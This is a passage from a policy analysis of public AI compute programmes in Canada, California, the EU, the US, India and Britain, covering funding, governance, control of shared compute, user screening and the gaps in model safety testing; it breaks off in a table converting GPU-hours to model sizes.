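Canada's public money has to cover both immediate needs and a new supercomputer. The *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, from the industry ministry (ISED), offers up to C$200 million to expand existing public systems, because new ones take time to build. In April 2026 the government invited proposals for the supercomputer, due 1 June. The law firm Torys (2026) put the funding on offer at up to C$890 million, but the OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (AI SCIP)* (2026) gives C$705 million. Only the lower figure fits the original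 budget, since C$890 million plus the C$200 million for existing systems exceeds C$1 billion. Either the government has added money or the larger figure covers more than the supercomputer.

ISED's *AI Compute Challenge* for private data centres favours projects that keep data under Canadian control and offer Canadian companies secure, affordable computing. The government helps pay to build these commercial facilities, whereas EuroHPC will pay for gigafactories by buying computing hours once they are running.

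The Access Fund is the simplest of the three. A small or medium-sized company buys time from a cloud provider, and the government covers part of the bill. India also subsidises rented chips, but it first makes providers compete to set a low hourly rate. Without a step like that, providers can capture some of the subsidy by raising their prices, especially when chips are scarce.

The fund opened in June 2025. Almost eleven months later, the Government of Canada (2026) announced C$66 million for 44 projects, an average of C$1.5 million each. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, called the fund oversubscribed, although the government had by then awarded only 22% of the money. So far, choosing among applicants seems to have been at least as much of a bottleneck as the size of the budget.

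Even so, the government's June 2026 strategy, "AI for All", adds C$700 million to the fund, as Quartz (2026) reported. That brings the fund to C$1 billion, as much as the original budget for public machines, and raises its share of the total from 15% to 37%.

There is a good case for these subsidies, because a company can start work as soon as it has a cloud contract and the government doesn't end up with ageing chips. But they leave the country with no new machine when the money runs out. Much of the fund will also probably go to foreign cloud companies until the new Canadian data centres open, which conflicts with the strategy's stated aim of "sovereign" computing. The government admits in its strategy document, as quoted by The Logic, that smaller companies have "no affordable domestic option" for computing.

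### California's plan without a budget

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, provides for CalCompute, a public cloud that would give more people access to AI computing. CalCompute would be "fully owned and hosted", preferably within the University of California, with its own staff to run it and train users. The law also sets safety rules for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

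SB 53 does not create the cloud. It calls for a 14-member consortium to design one:

| Seats | Members | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Universities, other research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labour organisations | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

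The Secretary, who belongs to the governor's administration, therefore fills eight of the 14 seats. Members receive expenses but no pay, and the consortium dissolves once it has delivered its report. The report is due by 1 January 2027 and must cover:

- the public, private and non-profit cloud infrastructure that California already has;
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money;
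- who should govern it and how it should operate;
- the terms of use, including how to choose users and projects;
- the state's technology workforce and CalCompute's part in strengthening it;
- any planned partnerships or contracts with companies and other outside bodies;
- ways to give priority to the existing public-sector workforce.

However, this part of SB 53 takes effect only when the Legislature funds it, and the state budget as revised in May 2026 did not include CalCompute. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says the official consortium cannot form without that funding. The January deadline therefore has no legal force.

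An independent group has taken on the job, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). With the agency's approval, the group set up its own consortium, which includes researchers from seven Californian universities and organisations such as Empire AI, New York's shared computing programme. It appealed for donations on Manifund, a charitable funding site, and expects to finish a report by 1 January. The group can map who has computers and who needs them, but the Speaker and the Senate did not choose its members, so unions and consumer advocates lack the guaranteed voice that SB 53 would have given them. Legislators may treat the report as advice from people who already want CalCompute.

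The Government Operations Agency's November 2026 report on AI safety, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), mainly proposes mandatory safety standards, independent testing of AI companies and emergency shutdown powers. According to StateScoop, it also recommends building CalCompute and letting independent researchers use it to test advanced models and look for security risks. AI developers would pay fees to the organisations that verify their safety, and a surcharge on those fees would fund CalCompute.

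This would spare CalCompute a yearly fight over the state budget, but the amount could be small. If developers paid $100 million a year in fees, a 5% surcharge would raise $5 million. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 190 GPUs all year, which is enough to be useful for research but far fewer than Isambard-AI has.

The plan would also change the purpose of CalCompute. Daniel Romo, who directs the independent consortium, supports safety testing but told StateScoop that it was "such a small aspect" of what communities need. Universities and non-profits want computing for their own projects. If the money comes from safety fees, developers could fairly object to paying for a hospital's chatbot or a student's thesis. Britain avoids this objection by paying for AIRR from general public funds and giving its safety institute a separate track.

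### Merit, order of arrival or government priority

Three hypothetical teams each want the last 600,000 GPU-hours on a public machine. A start-up applied first, a group of linguists has the best reviews, and a fusion laboratory works in a field the government has named a priority. EuroHPC's Regular mode, which selects on scientific merit, would favour the linguists. Its AI for Science mode would give the hours to the start-up, provided its proposal passed the minimum standard. Britain's AI for Science call would favour the fusion laboratory.

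Selection by merit is the best protection against weak projects and political favourites, because experts compare the proposals. But it takes months, and strong teams tend to win.

Allocating by order of arrival is quick and takes little administration, and for small awards its mistakes hardly matter. A wasted Gateway award uses 0.02% of Isambard-AI's yearly hours, whereas a wasted award of 1.4 million hours uses almost 3%. For large awards, the rule favours institutions with staff who write proposals, as Subbarao complained about India.

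Government priority is the most contentious of the three methods, but Britain's guarantee makes sense because some work fares badly under the other two. Testing one AI model after another for the same dangers may produce few original papers, so scientific reviewers could easily rank it below a new idea. A safety institute may also need chips within days of a model's release, too soon to wait for a panel or a place in the queue.

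The case is weaker for start-ups. Sovereign AI both invests in companies and gives them computing time, so it has a financial reason to keep supporting a company whose results disappoint. Priorities can also change with the government, as NAIRR's did between 2024 and 2025, so a researcher who plans a five-year project around a minister's list is taking a risk even if the project gets a good review.

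## Who controls a shared pool of compute?

In every large programme, different organisations pay for the chips, run them and choose who uses them. The table compares their rights. Its gigafactory column is based on the July 2026 call, under which public bodies buy computing time instead of equipment.

| | EuroHPC supercomputers | EU gigafactories | NAIRR | IndiaAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | EuroHPC, alone or with the host country | The consortium | Universities, federal laboratories and companies | Cloud companies |
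| Who runs them | The hosting entity | The consortium's hosting entity | Each provider | Each cloud company |
| Who picks users | EuroHPC for the EU's hours, host countries for theirs | EuroHPC and the states for the hours they buy, the consortium for the rest | Reviewers, then a committee of providers | The government |
| Who can refuse or stop a user | The hosting entity, under its terms of use | The consortium; a public body must approve sensitive contracts with non-EU customers | Each provider, under its own terms | The government can refuse or withhold support |
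| Who sees usage records | The hosting entity; EuroHPC gets reports and can audit | The consortium; EuroHPC gets yearly data on the EU's hours | Each provider; NSF gets reports from users | Each cloud company; the government sees the hours it subsidises |
| Who can leave | Any member, six months after giving notice | Public buyers commit for five years | Donors can stop giving | Cloud companies, when their three-year listing ends |

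### Hours in proportion to money

European countries have a good reason to stay in EuroHPC because they get computing hours in proportion to what they pay. A country that hosts a mid-range machine also takes over EuroHPC's share of it once the machine's value has been written off. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft contract for a machine in Greece, sets that period at five years. A member that leaves must still meet the commitments it made before it gave notice.

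The same rule favours countries with money. Those that can't afford to host alone can join a group and share its hours, as Cyprus, North Macedonia and Montenegro did with Greece. In answers to governments' questions published before the call for gigafactories, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking said that states that commit no money take no part in the joint purchase. States that commit money but don't host a gigafactory may still buy hours.

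Eighteen EU countries had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the call opened, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Wealth does not fully explain which countries signed, since Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia had, while the Netherlands, Austria and Luxembourg had not. Researchers in the other nine countries can still compete for the EU's own hours, but this reduces the effect of the rule only to the extent that those hours are available.

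Paying more into a shared pool is a more reliable way to get computing hours than votes. Under the 2021 regulation (on EUR-Lex), the EU always holds half the votes on EuroHPC's Governing Board. To change the rules for using the EU's hours on a supercomputer, it also needs the support of at least half the participating states. Each state's vote counts equally, as at CERN. With 37 states, the EU needs 19, and an absent state counts as a vote against.

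Votes depend on financial contributions only when the board decides on a particular machine, for example whether to accept a supplier's bid or sell the machine. Suppose two states pay for the national part of a machine, one 60% and the other 40%. They hold 30% and 20% of the votes, and the EU holds the other 50%. A decision needs 75%, so of the two states, only the larger contributor can block it alone.

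The American and Indian programmes work differently. Companies that donate to NAIRR do not get hours back in proportion, so the arrangement itself gives them no incentive to stay. In India, ordinary users pay most of the cost, but the government decides who gets the subsidised rate. Proportional hours help governments that share a machine justify the expense at home, but a government that pays alone does not need them.

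### What operators know

EuroHPC's draft agreement requires the host to record access time and resource use "in a traceable and auditable way" and to send regular reports. EuroHPC may audit how the host allocates and uses the machine's hours. But the host country selects users for its own share, so EuroHPC learns about those users only afterwards, through the reports or an audit.

The host can learn more about an AI training run than a funder that reads a quarterly report. Under terms that LUMI (2026) updated in February, users let the operator access their data and software to keep the service secure and running, for example through automated monitoring for intrusions. How much an operator can learn about a training run this way is a technical question. The host still relies on others for some facts, since a project's lead researcher adds its members and must make sure that someone has checked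 their identities.

The gap will be wider at the gigafactories, because the Council of the European Union limited their yearly reports to the EU's computing hours. The 2021 regulation sets no such limit on reports about EuroHPC's supercomputers.

NAIRR also fits the pattern. A company that donates cloud time can see how researchers use its chips, while NSF relies on short reports from the researchers.

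India's government pays by the hour, so it needs a count of the hours, but a bill for 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s does not show what the chips computed. In the dispute over Sarvam's Chinese models, the ministry relied partly on the company's account. Under the new five-year purchases, the government will pay for idle hours too, so it will have a stronger financial reason to track how many hours people use, though not what they use them for.

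Operators can also act on what they know. LUMI's operators can refuse to open an account, and they can suspend one without notice after unauthorised use or if they have good reason to suspect a breach of the terms. CINECA (2024), which runs Leonardo, reserves a right of suspension in its rules on programs that endanger the system. In Sofia, PetaSC's *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* applies to everyone who uses the Discoverer supercomputer, whether their hours came from EuroHPC, a national call or a commercial contract. So users who win an award from EuroHPC must also accept and follow the host's rules to use a machine.

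### Chip makers, cloud companies and donors

Suppliers have no seat on EuroHPC's board or India's selection committee, but they can limit what both are able to offer. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), provide a useful way to see where this power comes from. They divide "compute sovereignty", a country's control over AI computing, into three levels:

- how much AI computing is on the country's territory;
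- the nationality of the companies that own the data centres;
- the nationality of the companies that sell the chips inside them.

They applied this to nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the providers' 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suited to training. The count leaves out public supercomputers such as EuroHPC's, so it understates what some governments control. The three levels apply equally well to those machines.

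LUMI is in Finland, and European public bodies own and run it, so it passes the first two tests, but its AI chips come from AMD, an American company. Vista, which is in NAIRR's catalogue, passes all three for the United States because an American university centre runs it in Texas with chips from NVIDIA, also an American company. In India, the answer depends on the provider. Yotta is an Indian company with NVIDIA chips in Indian data centres, so it passes the same two tests as LUMI. A user who picks the 40 GB A100 server from the mission's price list gets it through a reseller of Amazon's cloud, and so depends on American companies for both the cloud service and the chips.

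The third level covers the companies that sell chips and leaves out manufacturing. NVIDIA and AMD have most of their AI chips made in Taiwan, so even Vista depends on a foreign supplier.

One risk at the third level is that a supplier stops selling. Another, which LUMI's case shows, is that the supplier's home country influences who may use chips that Europeans have already bought. According to LUMI's export rules (2026), its contracts with American vendors forbid uses that would violate US export restrictions or sanctions. LUMI required every user to accept the new terms by 12 April 2026 or lose access. NAISS (2026), which runs Sweden's national research computers, describes the same obligation in its own vendor contracts.

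Suppose a chemist works for an institute under US but not EU sanctions. European law would let the chemist use LUMI, but LUMI's contracts could require it to refuse, even though the US government has no vote in EuroHPC and did not pay for LUMI. According to LUMI's terms, hardware and software makers may also restrict use to research, or to people with certain nationalities or employers.

American and European sanctions overlap a great deal, however, and few LUMI users are likely to be in the chemist's position. A chip already in a Finnish data centre will also keep working if its maker has a dispute with the EU, at least until it needs spare parts or new software. Suppliers have the most leverage just before a purchase, and pool operators must buy new hardware every few years.

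A foreign operator can have more lasting influence because it controls the machines every day. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The estimate is rough because it relies on public information. The study points out that Washington could use these operators to regulate chips already abroad, which export controls on new sales can't easily do. It concludes that building a data centre at home does not guarantee a government control over it. EuroHPC's public hosts and the rule that Europeans must own a gigafactory's coordinator protect much better against control by foreign operators than against dependence on foreign chips.

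The European Commission has also tried to secure chips, signing letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States. The letters are meant to give gigafactory consortia "seamless access" to hardware. Consortia may buy from any supplier in Europe or "likeminded countries", but The Next Web (2026) expects the chips to come overwhelmingly from these three companies.

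Having three suppliers should help if one raises prices or runs short. It does little to reduce political risk, because all three must obey American export law. A letter of intent normally records a plan without obliging anyone to deliver, and a chip company can't promise an export licence on its government's behalf. A Council of the European Union document on semiconductors describes the EU as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, and lists "coercive pressure" among the risks.

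The January 2026 regulation also lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts for AI chips. These contracts set terms in advance, and all the consortia could use them. Buying for seven gigafactories at once would give EuroHPC more bargaining power than any single consortium has. It could ask for guaranteed delivery dates, a long-term supply of spare parts and perhaps narrower restrictions on users.

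Some suppliers now sell products meant to reduce countries' dependence on them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed such products from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. They can give a country more control over its data centres, its data and models that run locally, but the researchers found that they often change the form of the dependence instead of ending it.

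Donors to NAIRR can withdraw much faster than a chip maker can, as the pauses at NVIDIA's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services showed. All three companies are American, so even a programme that passes every test of national sovereignty can depend on companies it does not control.

### Who could stop a dangerous project?

Suppose a Danish laboratory wins six months on LUMI to train a model that designs proteins. Denmark's government considers the work vital for vaccines, but Finland's government comes to believe the model could help someone design toxins and wants the training to stop.

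If the computing hours come from Denmark's own share of LUMI, Denmark chose the project and EuroHPC's board does not vote on it. If they come from the EU's share, Finland can raise the matter at the board, where it has one vote among 37 and needs the EU's support. The 2021 regulation gives no state the right to suspend another country's project. Its national veto covers only the use of a state's own money for research grants to its own applicants, not computing time. The board could tighten the access rules, but under the draft hosting agreement EuroHPC must tell the host about such changes at least 15 working days before they apply.

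CSC, the Finnish organisation that runs LUMI, could act the same day, but it would need grounds under its terms, which forbid illegal activity, breaches of export rules and any use other than the one approved. According to LUMI's guidance, results and expertise from the machine can count as dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), so a plan to send the model abroad might give CSC grounds to act. If the laboratory breaks no law and does what its application described, none of these grounds clearly applies. Finland would then need a national law or order, and CSC would probably comply because it belongs to the Finnish state and Finnish universities.

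Denmark would have trouble getting the project restarted. The draft agreement requires the host to carry out the board's decisions on the EU's hours and to treat users without discrimination. Disputes under it go to the EU's Court of Justice, but the six months would probably be over before the court ruled. Denmark could also threaten to leave EuroHPC, but leaving takes six months too. In practice, it is much easier to stop a project than to force a host to run one, which gives the host country the advantage.

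When the EU itself wants a project for its security and defence, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access on request. The board sets the conditions in advance but does not vote on the case. The regulation does not specify which EU institution makes the request, although the Commission represents the EU on the board. Under the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC was to "focus on civilian applications", which a state could have cited when objecting to a military project, but the version of that article adopted in January 2026 omits the phrase. For AI Factories, an objecting state could still cite the requirement that AI be "trustworthy and ethical" when arguing its case to the board, but the requirement does not give it the power to suspend anything.

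A national programme doesn't face disputes between member states, but cutting off a project's compute may do less to stop the work, because the team may be able to get compute elsewhere. If Argonne refused to run a NAIRR project on its machines, the committee could offer the team another provider's machines. India's ministry can withhold the next instalment of support from a company building a model, but the company can continue on chips it rents privately.

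At a gigafactory, the consortium would usually make the decision, since European customers don't need the public governance body's approval. But the regulation requires each hosting agreement to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU to protect its security and strategic interests. That could include giving a named person the power to suspend a project and setting a deadline for review. EuroHPC hasn't chosen the consortia yet, so it still has time to write this power into the agreements.

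## What safety and security checks do the programmes make?

The programmes check who their users are and what they plan to do with the chips, but they rarely check the AI models that users build. LUMI's terms of use, EuroHPC's 2024 call for AI projects and the gigafactory rules on security and screening do not require anyone to test a finished model for dangerous abilities. A few clauses do concern models, and the EU's AI Act separately imposes duties on developers of very large models.

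The table shows the main conditions. LUMI stands in for EuroHPC's supercomputers, because each host writes its own terms.

| | LUMI | EU gigafactories | NAIRR | IndiaAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the user? | Work email, login through an accepted institution, promises about sanctions | The consortium screens everyone; some non-EU users need public approval | A post at an eligible US institution; providers may add checks | Government login; an official checks documents |
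| What is the project for? | Purpose agreed before the account opens | The consortium designs the screening | Reviewers read a short proposal | A committee reads requests above 5,000 GPU-hours |
| How are data and accounts protected? | Limits on staff access; written description of personal data | Core data stays in the EU; extra security for sensitive work | Varies by provider; a secure branch for private data | Approved internet addresses, extra login step, audits |
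| What do users or operators report? | Progress on request; a final report to EuroHPC | Yearly data on the EU's hours | Progress and final reports | Model builders must show that they have reached milestones |
| Does anyone test the model? | Not under the terms of use | Not under the screening rules; safety tools are among the services | Not part of the review | Not among the portal's security measures |

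### Who the user is

Clause 3 of LUMI's terms requires applicants to give a work email address and log in through an identity system that LUMI accepts. A university or employer usually vouches for them. The lead researcher must check the identities of team members, so CSC, which runs the machine, relies heavily on others to verify users. Users who leave their organisation lose the right to use LUMI unless the lead researcher agrees to keep them on the project.

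Under LUMI's export rules, users also confirm that they are not on a sanctions list, will not use the machine in a sanctioned country, and have no affiliation with organisations operating in one. The last condition is so broad that, read literally, it would exclude an employee of an Austrian bank with a branch in Moscow.

EuroHPC mainly checks where an applicant is based. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024) also required the lead researcher to have an employment contract lasting at least three months after the computing time ended. These conditions make it harder to apply through a shell company, but they reveal little about who owns an applicant company.

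India's government login and document checks are better evidence of an applicant's identity than a colleague's assurance. But the documents mostly show whether the applicant is eligible, and a researcher with 150 citations can still have a dangerous project.

NAIRR leaves much of the safety and security checking to its providers. Argonne and the other Department of Energy laboratories, for example, must approve foreign nationals before giving them access. That requirement comes from the department's general rules on foreign visitors and remote users, which are older than NAIRR.

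Britain's checks focus on foreign partners. UKRI expects the organisations it funds to follow its Trusted Research and Innovation principles, which include checking international collaborators. It can also ask applicants how they will limit the risks. Many foreign researchers also need clearance under the government's Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can work on sensitive subjects at a British university. This is an immigration requirement, so it applies whether or not they use a public supercomputer. Both sets of rules are meant to stop sensitive knowledge from reaching hostile states.

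### What the project is for

Clause 1 of LUMI's terms limits users to the purpose for which they received access, which an application, research plan or contract can define. If a group wins computing time for a model that translates Finnish and then trains one that writes malware, CSC can therefore suspend its account without proving that the second model is illegal.

Before granting access, EuroHPC examines a project's purpose more closely in some access modes than in others. In its 2024 AI call, two independent experts scored each project's excellence, impact and plan. For Playground access, EuroHPC JU checks only eligibility and technical fit, and the checks for Fast Lane are much the same.

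EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications* (2025) lists supporting ethical AI as an aim, and its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) has a similar focus. But ethics is not one of the three criteria that the experts score. A reviewer with ethical concerns about a project could give it a low mark for impact, but another might judge the same project on its science alone.

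The 2024 amendment to EuroHPC's regulation also restricts AI Factories to "trustworthy and ethical" AI. The EU's best-known explanation of "trustworthy" is a set of guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The guidelines list seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and technical robustness. These are useful for designing, for example, a hospital's diagnostic tool, but they set no threshold for a reviewer to decide that a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release.

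None of NAIRR's six review criteria deals directly with misuse. The pilot made safe, secure and trustworthy AI a priority in 2024, and its later list of priorities included making AI more interpretable and secure. These priorities help safety researchers get computing time, but they don't make a biologist's model safer when the biologist applies under a different heading.

In India, the committee considers the project itself only when a request is too large for automatic approval.

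### Military use

In the 2024 AI call, EuroHPC applicants promised not to use their results for military purposes. The promise appears in a paragraph about publicity. It restricts only how the results are used, so a defence company could in principle apply with a civilian project. It would be hard to enforce, because the final report is due within three months of the end of the project, but a military customer might appear years later.

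The EU has since become more open to defence work. The Council of the European Union's January 2026 regulation drops the phrase about focusing on civilian applications and lists security among the needs that EuroHPC's technologies should serve. It also requires the Governing Board to write access rules for security-related projects that use the EU's share of a gigafactory.

EuroHPC JU's tender specifications give "defence-related research" as an example of a sensitive workload that a gigafactory might run. Such work requires stronger physical security and compliance with NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. A gigafactory doesn't have to be able to handle formally classified information, but evaluators can give a bid credit for the ability to isolate national security work from other users.

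In 2026 the Commission also opened the European Innovation Council's programmes to defence and dual-use technology, including AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*. The council can give grants of up to €2.5 million and invest up to €30 million in a company's shares. Some winners of its awards can also skip the evaluation for AI Factory time. If a start-up makes navigation software for both ambulances and military drones, one EU body might therefore fund the whole product while another, if it has kept the 2024 promise, lets the start-up use the results from its AI Factory time only for the ambulances.

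### How data and accounts are protected

Many of LUMI's requirements here come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The user takes on the duties of the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data, and CSC is the "processor", which handles the data on the user's behalf. Under the processing agreement from LUMI (2026), users must describe in writing the types of personal data they will process and the groups of people it concerns. Users alone are responsible for the data's legality.

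If a hospital trains a model on patients' scans without the right to use them for this purpose, the hospital is responsible, and CSC may never find out. CSC must keep the files secure. The measures published by LUMI (2026) limit each employee's access to what the job requires and include security training and confidentiality agreements for staff who handle personal data.

Clause 4 of the terms of use forbids users to share passwords or get around security controls, and requires them to report a stolen login promptly. The terms have no special category for model weights, so these count as user content like any other file. A powerful model would therefore get no extra protection against theft unless the user and CSC arranged it.

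IndiaAI lists four measures: IP address whitelisting, multi-factor authentication, role-based access rights, and regular audits. Whitelisting limits connections to approved internet addresses. A thief with a researcher's password would also need a second proof of identity and a connection from one of those addresses. These are sensible defences against outsiders, but they do not restrict what the researcher can train. The portal does not describe what the auditors examine.

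The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy led NAIRR Secure, a separate branch of the NAIRR pilot. It was meant for research that uses private data such as health records, which a normal shared machine may not be allowed to hold. The extra security protects the patients in the records, so a project that uses only public text can train a far more capable model without it.

The greatest concern at the gigafactories is foreign access. The operator must store and process data from the facility's core operations, including logs and metadata, only in the EU and under the law of a member state. The tender specifications also require protection against foreign laws that could force a company to hand over data held in Europe. Large customers such as cloud companies are responsible for data in their own part of the facility.

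### What users and operators must report

EuroHPC's 2024 call required a final report on each project's results and on how well the machine had met the team's needs. If a team didn't submit one, future applications from anyone in its research group could be disqualified. EuroHPC could publish the report, along with the team members' names and affiliations, starting a year after the project ended. LUMI may also publish a project's name, description and use of computing time. Outsiders can find out who used the machine and roughly why, but they may learn little about what the resulting model can do.

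LUMI's strictest reporting duty concerns export controls and sanctions. If it has reason to suspect a breach of either, Finnish law requires it to notify the foreign ministry's export control unit. CSC must also report suspected crimes to the police. Users and the bodies that allocate computing time must tell LUMI about illegal research or other acts that may break its rules.

This is the quickest way a government could learn of a dangerous project, but it applies only when the project may also have broken a law or LUMI's rules. If a laboratory discovers during an approved project that its model is unexpectedly good at planning cyberattacks, LUMI's terms give it no clear duty to tell anyone. The lead researcher must report on progress if LUMI asks, but LUMI would need to know there was a reason to ask.

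### Whether anyone tests the model

The clearest rule about models is in CSC's *Aitta Terms Of Use*, which cover a different service that provides access to AI models. The terms forbid using Aitta to develop or supply any model that is listed as a controlled dual-use item or that "could be used for prohibited military, weapons, or surveillance purposes". Users who breach them can lose access immediately.

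This clause depends on what a model could do, so a user with an innocent purpose can still breach it. It is also too broad to apply easily. Many capable language models could help with surveillance, for example by summarising intercepted messages. The clause doesn't say how to decide which models go too far, so in practice CSC would probably rely on users' honesty and act only in obvious cases.

LUMI's export rules affect models less directly. Users must not send results to countries under sanctions or export restrictions, and sending them to other countries may still require a licence under EU law. EU law also has a catch-all rule that covers items not on the control list when the authorities tell an exporter that an item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

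Export law is a poor substitute for a safety test. It controls transfers out of the EU, so it mostly does not apply to a dangerous model that stays in Europe. It also generally exempts software and technology that are already public. Clause 2 of LUMI's terms requires researchers to publish their results unless they have agreed otherwise. This is a good default for most science, but in the rare case of a dangerous model it favours release.

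The gigafactory rules contain a similar default. Article 12b(11) lets the EU give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models, and the EU will choose the projects through a competition. The developers must make the models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses, but the article does not require the models to pass a safety test before release. EuroHPC could add that requirement to the competition, which would be easier before the first award than after a developer has finished a model.

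Gigafactories will sell some safety tools. The most complete level of service in the tender includes "AI guardrails for safety and compliance", along with auditing tools that help users follow laws such as the AI Act. Public money will buy some of this service for public administrations and small firms. A town hall that uses a ready-made chatbot could therefore get a model with safeguards. An expert team that rents the chips and trains its own model doesn't have to use these tools.

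NAIRR has another exception, because some of its donors provide models instead of chips. A researcher who uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through NAIRR has to follow the company's usage policies, which forbid uses such as developing weapons. The company also tests its models before release and can monitor their use for misuse, but it can't monitor a model that the researcher trains on a university's supercomputer.

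Britain's AI Security Institute is the institution best suited to carrying out safety and security checks, but its reserved time on AIRR is for its own research and evaluations. AIRR does not require every user's model to pass the institute's checks.

The programmes have practical reasons not to test every model. Most users train small models or adapt existing ones, computing centres employ few specialists in dangerous capabilities, and a team may finish its model on another machine. These reasons are weaker for the largest awards, because EuroHPC takes four to six months to review Regular and Extreme Scale applications, and requiring tests of the most capable general-purpose models before release would affect few teams.

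### Screening at the gigafactories

The July 2026 tender contains the broadest screening duty in any of the programmes. A gigafactory must have a "robust screening mechanism" for user requests, covering all of the facility's computing capacity "without exception". The duty therefore applies to commercial customers as well as users of publicly funded hours. It also applies to capacity that a cloud company resells, regardless of that company's contract with the consortium.

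The public governance body must approve access agreements for users from outside the EU in advance if the agreements might raise strategic or security concerns. Under the January 2026 regulation, users from outside the EU must also meet the same eligibility conditions as foreign members of a consortium.

Screening will be hardest to put into practice when computing capacity is resold. Suppose an American cloud company rents a tenth of a gigafactory in Spain and resells it to 3,000 customers, one of which is a software firm with 200,000 users. The tender requires screening of "final end-users", but it is unclear whether that means the cloud company's customers or the software firm's users. The cloud company may also refuse to give its customer list to the consortium, a potential competitor. The consortium could accept the cloud company's own checks and inspect a sample of them, or it could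 insist on the names of the largest users. The tender leaves bidders to propose a method.

It also leaves them to decide which questions to ask. A weak system would only check a company's name against a sanctions list, while a strong one would establish who controls the company, what it plans to train and how many chips it will use, and would repeat these checks if the plan changed. Evaluators will compare bids on screening, but it is only one of seven considerations under "quality of service", which is scored out of 15 and contributes at most 6 of the 100 points in the overall quality score. A bid needs at least 9 of those 15 points, so a consortium with excellent user support could probably pass with mediocre screening.

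The tender's stated reason for screening is to protect the EU's interests and security, the same reason the Council of the European Union gave for strengthening the limits on foreign members of consortia. The tender's security requirements and technical criteria do not mention models with dangerous capabilities, and neither does Article 12b. The consortium would screen a French company that wanted to train a model that is very good at finding software flaws, but it would not have to consider what the model might be able to do.

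"Security" could cover more than foreign ownership, though. If a company from outside Europe proposed to train a model for breaking into power grids, the governance body would have good grounds to refuse. EuroHPC could also require questions about models through the hosting agreements, so closing this gap would not need a new law.

### What the AI Act requires anyway

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to developers whether they train a model on a public supercomputer, in a gigafactory or on their own chips. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it.

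The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Article 55 then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model, including with attacks designed to expose its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

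The computing programmes leave out these tests. The Act's duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's SB 53 also puts its duties on the developer, but its threshold is ten times higher.

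Few users of today's public machines will come near the EU threshold. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million GPU-hours on H100s, which is more than EuroHPC's Large Scale call allows one project on MareNostrum 5. The imaginary company in Tallinn would use about 1.4 × 10²³ operations to train its language model, a seventieth of the threshold. The model would probably still count as general-purpose under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, where the usual starting point is 10²³. The company would then have to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it would not have to test for dangerous abilities.

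The gap is larger when a team adapts someone else's model. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than that. A team could do it within a Fast Lane award, and neither EuroHPC's review nor Article 55 would require a new safety test.

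The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. So a university could train a very large model for its own experiments without these duties, but they would apply if it put the model on the market.

A developer that crossed the threshold on a shared machine would need the operator's help, because it would be legally responsible for the security of a building it doesn't own and servers that other people also use. LUMI's terms offer little assurance, since clause 9 doesn't guarantee that connections to the service are completely secure. The developer would have to negotiate stronger protection before training began, or train the model elsewhere.

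## How large a model can be trained on shared public compute?

India's award to Sarvam, the largest public allocation described so far, would cover a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a twentieth of the largest run in Epoch AI's records. Most users of public machines get far less compute than Sarvam.

### From GPU-hours to model size

At the H100's practical speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one GPU-hour provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

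A common guide to getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Under the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with *N* parameters then needs 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² operations. The table uses this formula to convert several allocations into model sizes, assuming each team has H100s and spends every hour on a single run.

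| Allocation | GPU-hours | Operations | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, limit for automatic approval | 5,000 | 7 × 10²¹ | 8 billion |
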